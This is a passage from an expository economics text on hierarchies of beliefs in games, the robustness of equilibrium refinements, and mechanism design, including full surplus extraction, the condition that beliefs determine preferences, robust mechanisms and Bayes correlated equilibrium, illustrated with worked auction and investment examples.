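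With a common prior, agreeing isn't even 1/4-rationalizable. For it to be 1/4-rationalizable for a type of Ann, that type would have to assign probability at least 7/12 to the event that the state is the first one and Bob agrees, because 7/12 × 1 − 5/12 × 2 = −1/4. A type of Bob would likewise have to assign probability at least 7/12 to the event that the state is the second one and Ann agrees. These requirements contradict each other when we average over all such types using the common prior. So a common prior does restrict what players can do, even though it seemed to restrict nothing at any finite level of belief.

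The strategic topology is the coarsest one in which rationalizable behaviour varies continuously. *Uniform topologies on types* (2010) concludes that an analyst who allows any larger set of changes in high-order beliefs will make some prediction that isn't robust. In the strategic topology, some types have several rationalizable actions, and so do all types close enough to them.

We can describe a type more simply if we care about only one game. In the investment game, an infinite hierarchy matters only through which action the player loses, if either, and in which round. Ann-101 loses "invest" in round 102. *Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) proves that in any finite game, a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, can generate every possible sequence of surviving actions. A player with n actions can lose some of them at most n − 1 times, but any number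 of rounds may pass before a loss, so even a very short description of a type can depend on a very high level of belief. On this approach, what counts as a type also depends on the game, because two hierarchies that lead to the same deletions in one game may lead to different ones in another.

### What can the analyst observe?

Economists often choose among rationalizable outcomes using an extra criterion, called a *refinement*. When it is common knowledge that θ is 2/5, one refinement selects the equilibrium where both firms invest, because it pays both more. Another selects the equilibrium where neither invests, because investing is riskier. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that neither prediction is robust for an analyst who observes only finitely many levels of belief, with some error. Under their assumptions, a refinement's prediction is robust only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy,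 so refinements add no robust predictions to those rationalizability already gives.

This is a serious problem if types are states of mind. We could use bets to measure Ann's beliefs up to level 20, but the choice between the two equilibria might depend on level 101. Weinstein and Yildiz add that the players themselves have probably worked out only part of their beliefs. Dekel and Siniscalchi want epistemic game theory to show what partial knowledge of a player's hierarchy implies about play. They see little point in applying a theorem to a player whose whole hierarchy we know, since we could just calculate that player's best replies. But if our knowledge stops at a finite level, no refinement can give a sharper robust answer than rationalizability.

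The theorem shows that such nearby types are possible, not that they are likely. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that an analyst with a prior over the possible models can do better. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that θ = 2/5 is common knowledge and a 10% chance of each of the two mail games. We observe ten levels of Ann's beliefs, all consistent with common knowledge. In either mail game, the probability of an exchange long enough to produce these beliefs is 1/2,048. By Bayes' rule, the chance that we are in a mail game is then about 1 in 8,000, so we can safely apply a refinement to the common-knowledge game.

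This calculation makes sense if types come from an information process that we understand. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris took this approach in 1997, counting a model as close to common knowledge only if its prior makes other payoffs unlikely. By this standard, the two mail games are no longer equally good objections. If θ = −2/5 is rare, the chain that leads to holding back still works as long as messages get lost just as rarely. The chain that leads to investing needs more than a third of messages to get lost. With that many lost, if θ = 6/5 is rare, Bob-0 will assume that the message to him probably got lost, and the chain doesn't start.

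The analyst's choice depends on where the types come from. If two firms receive forecasts whose errors are well documented, we can justify using a global game and ruling out types that the forecasts couldn't produce. We still need to know about both public and private forecasts, since the Morris–Shin example shows that a public one can reverse the prediction. If the firms' beliefs come from temperament, rumour and habit, a prior over models is another guess about beliefs that nobody has measured. Weinstein and Yildiz think that cases like this, with no ex ante stage, are common.

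### Keeping some facts commonly known

The richness assumption is also open to question. Penta (2013) points out that it rules out essentially all common knowledge about payoffs, so in many settings it sets a stricter test than a prediction needs to pass. For example, suppose it is common knowledge that θ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Then neither action is ever dominant, so no chain can start. For every type, investing is a best reply to a rival who always invests, and holding back is a best reply to a rival who always holds back, so both actions are rationalizable. Small changes in high-order beliefs therefore can't overturn a refinement that selects one of them.

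Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, extends this approach to games with several moves and drops the richness assumption altogether. Wang shows that a standard version of forward induction is robust to uncertainty about high-order beliefs. Under richness, forward induction would not narrow the prediction, because any surprising move could be rational for some payoffs. In the venue game, for example, Bob might prefer Ann's favourite venue.

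Wang also shows that relaxing one assumption can make predictions sharper. Suppose Ann and Bob choose venues at the same time, but they are uncertain whether Bob can see Ann's choice before he makes his. If it is common knowledge that Ann can never see Bob's choice, the strongest robust refinement predicts that both go to her favourite venue, as they would if she openly chose first.

However, keeping payoffs commonly known doesn't always help. In games that can go on forever, Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, find that suitable high-order beliefs can make any feasible, individually rational payoffs the only rationalizable ones. This holds even if the nearby types believe that the repeated game's payoff structure and the discount factor are common knowledge.

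### A grain of naiveté

In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, Heifetz and Kets (2018) keep the richness assumption but question whether it is common belief that everyone reasons without limit. Their example is the investment game with θ equal to either 2 or −1. A firm that gives θ = 2 probability q expects θ to be 3q − 1. Whatever it expects its rival to do, it invests if q is above 2/3 and holds back if q is below 1/3. Between those values, its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

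Heifetz and Kets assume that a firm with a belief about θ but none about its rival's beliefs treats any action by its rival as possible. If q is at or near 1/2, both actions are rationalizable for this firm. The same holds for a firm with q = 1/2 that reasons one level further and believes it faces the first kind of firm, since its rival might do either. We can repeat this step until we reach a firm that reasons without limit, believes that its rival does too, believes that its rival believes this, and so on through a hundred levels, with a limited reasoner appearing only after that. Both actions are rationalizable for this firm and for every type close to it.

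The mail game's chain starts from a distant type with a dominant action. Here the distant type could take either action, so uncertainty about its choice spreads along the chain. For a class of such models, Heifetz and Kets prove that every *strict* Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type would lose by changing its action, is robust. An analyst can then use a refinement to choose among these equilibria, and must do so to get a sharper prediction. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends the result in global games to cases where limited reasoning is only an "extremely remote rumor".

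There is some evidence that people have such doubts. *All Types Naive and Canny*, an earlier working paper by Heifetz and Kets (2012), cites comments from participants in number-guessing experiments. Some participants saw where unlimited reasoning would lead but didn't expect everyone else to follow it. Wang mentions related work by Germano and co-authors, in which doubts about rationality also make refinements robust.

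The result depends on how the players think a naive rival will behave. Suppose they expect random choices, as in most level-k models, and q is 0.6, so the expected θ is 0.8. Against a rival who invests half the time, investing is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the least sophisticated firm has to invest. A firm with the same q that believes it faces this one also has to invest, and the chain again leads to a single action. Both actions remain possible only if the players suspect that there might be a naive rival and are also unsure what that rival will do.

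## What goes wrong in mechanism design if a type is only a valuation?

The rules of the investment game are given, but in *mechanism design* an economist chooses the rules, such as how an auction turns bids into a winner and a price. The rules have to work even though the economist can't see the players' private information. Tracking every level of the players' beliefs would make this very hard, so most models simplify by giving each player exactly one type for each valuation, which is what the object is worth to that player.

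Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, calls this the "traditional model", in which a bidder knows her own valuation and derives her beliefs about her rivals by conditioning a common prior on it. These models seldom state the beliefs, since anyone can calculate them from the prior. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, call such type spaces "naive".

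A full type combines a *payoff type*, which fixes the player's own preferences or valuation, with the player's beliefs. Treating a type as only a valuation makes the beliefs a function of the payoff type. Two people who would each pay $10,000 for a painting must then expect the same amount of competition. That assumption seems false of real bidders, and it gives the seller a surprising amount of power.

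### How the seller takes everything

Suppose Ann and Bob bid for an object that is worth either 10 or 6 to each of them, with these joint probabilities:

| | Bob values it at 10 | Bob values it at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann values it at 10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Ann values it at 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each bidder assigns probability 2/3 to the rival having the same valuation. In a *second-price auction*, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and a coin toss settles ties. Bidding one's true valuation is best whatever the rival does. If Ann's valuation is 10, she gains 4 when Bob bids 6 and nothing when he bids 10, so her expected gain is 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. If her valuation is 6, her expected gain is zero.

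The seller now adds a side payment. Ann pays 8/3 if Bob bids 10 and receives 4/3 if he bids 6, and Bob faces the same terms. Ann can't affect her side payment, because it depends only on Bob's bid, so she still bids her true valuation. With a valuation of 10, her expected side payment is

2/3 × 8/3 − 1/3 × 4/3 = 4/3

and with a valuation of 6 it is

1/3 × 8/3 − 2/3 × 4/3 = 0

The side payment takes exactly what each type expected to gain. The seller's average revenue rises from 22/3 to 26/3, which is the average of the higher valuation and therefore all the available value. The seller earns as much as one who knew the bidders' valuations, and the bidders gain nothing from their private information.

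This is an instance of a theorem in Crémer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988). With finitely many types, the seller can do this whenever no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs of that bidder's other types. With two types, their beliefs only have to differ. The condition would fail if there were a third type whose beliefs were halfway between those of the other two. That type would expect any side bet to cost, on average, the midpoint of what the other two expect it to cost, so no bet could be fair for the middle type and a bad deal for both of the others.

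Neeman describes another way to get the same result that shows more clearly where the seller's power comes from. Before the sale, the seller asks each bidder to choose one of two tickets. The "high" ticket pays its holder 6 if the rival also chooses "high" and costs 12 if the rival chooses "low". The "low" ticket works the other way round. Someone who thinks the rival is high with probability 2/3 expects to break even on the "high" ticket and to lose 6 on the "low" one. Someone with the opposite beliefs expects the reverse. Each bidder therefore reveals her beliefs by her choice of ticket, and expects to break even on it. Since her beliefs reveal her valuation, the seller can ask the winner for the full amount. A bidder with a valuation of 10 could save at most 4 by pretending to be low, which is less than the 6 she would expect to lose on the "low" ticket.

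These are the same kind of bets we used earlier to measure Bob's beliefs. Here the person offering them uses the answers to set a price.

### Why nobody sells paintings this way

Full extraction depends on bidders being willing to accept large bets. Let p be the probability that the valuations are equal. The required charge when the rival bids 10 is

4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)

which is 8/3 when p is 2/3. When p is 0.51, it is about 50, for an object worth at most 10. When p is exactly 1/2, both of Ann's types have the same beliefs and no side payment can treat them differently.

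Neeman reports that Crémer and McLean suggested their result would not hold if bidders disliked risk or couldn't pay large losses, and that Robert later confirmed this for nearly independent valuations. Laffont and Martimort found a similar problem when bidders can collude. The tickets are especially easy to abuse. If two bidders with a valuation of 10 agree to choose "low", each collects 6 from the seller, and one of them also buys the object cheaply.

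These practical objections leave open whether the theory would be sound for rich, honest bidders who don't mind risk. Neeman quotes McAfee and Reny, who thought such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Neeman himself attributes the problem to the types.

### A bidder who doesn't fit

Suppose there is also a hopeful type, who values the object at 10 but, like a low bidder, believes the rival will bid 10 with probability only 1/3. Assume this type is so rare that everyone else's beliefs stay practically the same.

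| Ann's valuation | Probability that Bob bids 10 | Expected gain in the auction | Expected side payment | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (hopeful) | 1/3 | 8/3 | 0 | 8/3 |

The seller made the bet fair under the low bidder's beliefs. The hopeful bidder has the same beliefs, so she expects to pay no net charge and keeps 8/3.

The seller can reduce this amount with a better mechanism, but can't eliminate it without giving up some sales. Suppose a low bidder wins with probability q and pays m on average. She takes part only if 6q − m is at least 0. A hopeful bidder has the same beliefs, so if she copies the low bidder, she expects the same q and m. Her expected gain is then 10q − m, which is at least 4q. If the object always goes to someone who values it most, and a coin toss settles ties, q is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the hopeful bidder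 keeps at least 4/3. To reduce this to zero, the seller would have to stop selling to low bidders.

Full extraction therefore needs a condition that Neeman calls *beliefs determine preferences*. It holds if, apart from types with probability zero, no two types of the same player have the same beliefs and different preferences. In symbols, for each belief b_i that player i might hold,

P(v_i | b_i) > 0 implies P(v_i′ | b_i) = 0 for every v_i′ ≠ v_i

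The low and hopeful bidders violate it. They aren't redundant types, because they want different things.

The condition that beliefs determine preferences has even larger effects when people pay for something jointly. Suppose villagers are deciding whether to install street lights that cost 0.2 per person. The lights are worth 0 or 1 to each villager, and 0.5 on average. Nobody can be forced to contribute. If the condition holds, a mechanism can use bets to find out what the lights are worth to each person and install them whenever they are worth the cost.

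Neeman proves that if beliefs don't determine preferences, the probability of getting the lights goes to zero as the village grows. The proof assumes that each valuation has at least some minimum probability, whatever a person believes. Once we know everyone's beliefs, their valuations are independent. Two types with the same beliefs assign the same probabilities to everyone else's types, so under a common prior, learning which of the two types Ann has gives us no information about her neighbours. In a large village, her answer then almost never decides the outcome. Ann, like everyone else, can say the lights are worth nothing to her and avoid paying, with almost no reduction in her chance of having them.

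Neeman reads a type psychologically, as a state of mind in which preferences and beliefs are separate parts. Neeman points out that economics and decision theory have usually treated them as separate, presumably because different mental processes produce them. The traditional model fits cases where a valuation is also information. If Ann values an oil field at 10 because of a good survey, the same survey gives her a reason to expect a high bid from Bob. But if she values a painting at 10 because she likes blue, it is less clear why her taste should determine what she believes about Bob's.

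### How unusual is full extraction?

If the number of types for each player is fixed, Crémer and McLean's condition holds for almost every prior. If we picked the numbers in Ann and Bob's table at random, Ann's two types would almost certainly have different beliefs. This made full extraction look like the normal case.

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argued that full surplus extraction looks normal because the number of types is fixed. A seller who finds two models plausible could also find a mixture of them plausible. Mixing two models with two types per player produces a model with four types per player, which is outside the family that Crémer and McLean considered. If beliefs fail to determine preferences in at least one of the models, they also fail to do so in the mixture, even if that model has a weight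 of only one in a million.

Priors for which beliefs determine preferences are therefore like the points on one edge of a triangle. A mixture of two points on the edge stays on the edge, but a mixture that includes any amount of a point from elsewhere in the triangle does not. Heifetz and Neeman prove that the set of priors allowing full extraction is small in this geometric sense. They also prove that it is "shy", the infinite-dimensional analogue of having zero volume.

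*Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (Chen and Xiong, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion using a topological definition of "generic", which depends on which priors are close to each other. The proof, as Gizatulina and Hellwig describe it, starts from a finite model in which Crémer and McLean's auction works, lowers everybody's payments slightly, and excludes any bidder who would still expect to lose money. The resulting auction extracts nearly all the expected surplus under every prior close enough to the finite model's prior. Every prior has finite models of this kind arbitrarily close to it.

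Much of the disagreement is about what counts as full extraction and what counts as typical. If one bidder in a thousand is hopeful, the seller in our example can't take everything, so Heifetz and Neeman's theorem applies. But the seller loses only about 8/3 × 1/1,000 per bidder, which is less than 0.003. If hopeful bidders are common, the loss is substantial, but we can find a nearby model without it by changing the hopeful bidder's beliefs very slightly. Once those beliefs no longer match the low bidder's exactly, the seller can usually tell the two apart with a large enough bet. The existence of such a model is a weak reason to expect full extraction in practice, since the seller would have to know the bidders' beliefs to several decimal places.

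Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Chen and Xiong on the mathematics and extend their result to models with infinitely many types and to cases where nobody can be excluded, such as the street lights. They also object that Heifetz and Neeman's result covers only families of models that contain all their own mixtures, a condition they consider restrictive. Both sides agree that nobody can extract the full surplus on the universal type space as a whole, where every belief about the other players goes with every possible valuation.

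They also agree that full extraction is unlikely in the real world. Gizatulina and Hellwig think the main reason is that designers don't know how beliefs depend on types. Some later results suggest that a little ignorance doesn't prevent full extraction. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) gives the designer only a set of possible beliefs for each type and finds that full extraction still works if the sets are small. In *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014), the seller doesn't know the distribution of valuations but can extract the full surplus after drawing a modest number of samples from it. However, samples of valuations reveal what bidders believe only if beliefs follow from valuations, so they wouldn't help a seller who can't tell hopeful bidders from low ones.

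### Rules that work for any beliefs

Robert Wilson wrote in 1987 that progress in game theory would depend on "successive reduction in the base of common knowledge" needed for its analyses. Bergemann and Morris follow Wilson in *Robust mechanism design* (2005) by assuming that the designer knows the possible payoff types but not the beliefs that go with them. A type t_i has a payoff type θ_i and, separately, a belief about the other players' types. The designer's rules must work for every type in every type space that can be built from the given payoff types.

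This seems to require checking infinitely many models, but there is often a much simpler test. Some type space contains an Ann with valuation 10 who is certain that Bob's valuation is 6, and another contains an Ann with the same valuation who is certain that his is 10. Telling the truth has to be best for both. If the rules choose the outcome f(θ) when everyone reports truthfully, they must therefore satisfy

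u_i(f(θ_i, θ_-i), θ) ≥ u_i(f(θ_i′, θ_-i), θ)

for every payoff type θ_i, every false report θ_i′ and every combination θ_-i of the others' payoff types. This is *ex post incentive compatibility*. Ann would not regret her honesty even after learning everyone else's payoff type, as long as the others were honest too. Conversely, if honesty is best against each possible θ_-i, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities she gives them.

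If each player's valuation depends only on that player's own payoff type, the condition means that honesty is best whatever the others report. If valuations also depend on the other players' types, the condition is weaker. Suppose Ann and Bob bid for an oil field, and each one's valuation is their own signal plus half the other's. The higher report wins, and the winner pays one and a half times the lower report. If Ann's signal is 8 and Bob's is 6, the field is worth 11 to her and costs her 9. If his signal is 10, winning would cost her 15 for a field worth 13, so she does better to lose. Honesty is therefore best for her whatever Bob's signal is, provided he reports it honestly. But if his signal is 2 and he reports 7, her honest report wins and she pays 10.5 for a field worth 9.

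Bergemann and Morris prove that implementation on every type space is equivalent to ex post implementation in what they call *separable* environments. These include cases where the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of payoff types, or can set money payments without restriction. The equivalence can fail if several outcomes are acceptable, because the mechanism can then choose among them based on the players' beliefs. It can also fail when payments have to balance. Any money paid to Ann to keep her honest must then come from Bob, and balancing the payments while keeping both honest may require payments that depend on their beliefs.

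Crémer and McLean's auction shows that a robust mechanism needs willing participants as well as honest bids. With the side payment, bidding one's valuation is still best for every belief. But an Ann who values the object at 6 and is certain that Bob will bid 10 expects to lose 8/3, so she stays away. If every type in every type space must be willing to take part, no bidder can lose money, whatever the rival bids. The seller therefore can't add a charge to the second-price auction for either of Bob's bids. When he bids 10, neither of Ann's payoff types gains anything from the auction, and when he bids 6, an Ann with valuation 6 gains nothing.

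The seller can still improve the auction by charging a bidder 8 instead of 6 for beating a bid of 6. An Ann with valuation 10 then gains 2 from honesty, and also 2 on average from bidding 6 and hoping to win the coin toss. Average revenue is

1/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 6 = 8

which is the most the seller can earn if honesty and taking part must both be safe against every bid. Compared with full extraction, the cost of robustness here is 2/3. The hopeful bidder keeps 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, the minimum we calculated for her.

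In robust mechanism design, the designer treats beliefs as real states of mind that she can't observe, and makes no use of them even when she has some idea of what they are. Yangfan Zhou (2025) studies an intermediate case, in which the designer has a probability distribution for some parts of the players' private information and judges a mechanism by its worst result over everything consistent with that distribution. For example, a seller might know how valuations are distributed but not what bidders believe about each other.

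### Predicting without knowing the information

An analyst who wants to predict behaviour under given rules faces the same ignorance. *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, a later proposal by the same two economists, extends Aumann's correlated equilibrium to games with an unknown payoff state. The mediator in this version also knows θ. A distribution P over payoff states and actions qualifies if it gives each θ its prior probability and if nobody gains by disobeying an instruction:

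Σ P(θ, a_i, a_-i) · [u_i(θ, a_i, a_-i) − u_i(θ, b_i, a_-i)] ≥ 0

for every instruction a_i and alternative b_i, where the sum runs over θ and a_-i. These distributions are exactly the ones that could result from a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if the players had some extra information or other. The analyst doesn't have to say what the information is, because the instructions stand in for it.

In the opening example, Ann and Bob decide whether to expand, and demand is equally likely to be high or low. Suppose we know the payoffs but don't know what either firm knows about demand. How often could both expand when demand is low, and lose 4 each?

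In high demand, the two firms' combined profit is at most 4, which they earn when only one of them expands. Demand is high half the time, so high demand adds at most 2 to their combined average profit. Each firm can guarantee itself 0 by holding back, so low demand can subtract at most 2 from that average. If both expand in low demand, they lose 8 together, so the probability that demand is low and both expand is at most 2/8 = 1/4.

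A mediator can reach this limit. When demand is high, the mediator picks one firm at random and tells only that firm to expand. When demand is low, the mediator tosses a coin and tells both firms to expand or both to hold back. A firm told to expand is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 4 by doing so, and a firm told to hold back would be equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 by expanding. Expanding has an expected gain of zero in either case, so neither firm has a reason to disobey.

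Therefore, whatever the firms know, they will both expand into low demand at most a quarter of the time. If we also know that Ann sees demand, we can require that she has at least this information. She then never expands when demand is low, so the limit falls to zero. A type here is information, but the analyst lists only the part that is known to exist. The method still assumes that the players share a prior and are in equilibrium, so the bound may not hold for firms that disagree as Ann and Bob did about their costs.

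### In defence of simple type spaces

Using one type per valuation is an assumption about who knows what, and in some markets that assumption is still reasonable. If bidders for oil fields get their valuations from surveys with well-documented errors, their beliefs about each other follow from their survey results. A seller who insists on robustness gives up revenue to protect against bidders who may not exist. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* calls assumptions about who knows what "crucial modeling decisions", and choosing a list of types means making such assumptions.

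Most applied models also assume that valuations are independent. Every type of a bidder then has the same beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are common knowledge. Independence is less realistic than Crémer and McLean's correlated valuations, but it stops the seller from using bets to discover valuations. A modeller who wants to study reserve prices or free riding may choose it for that reason.

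Neeman's results give this choice some support. In the village, valuations are correlated overall but independent once we know everyone's beliefs, and people free-ride much as they do in the independent model. If we make the more realistic assumption that valuations are correlated but still treat a type as only a valuation, the model predicts no free-riding at all. Making only the valuations more realistic worsens the prediction because the model still doesn't allow two people to have different valuations but the same beliefs.
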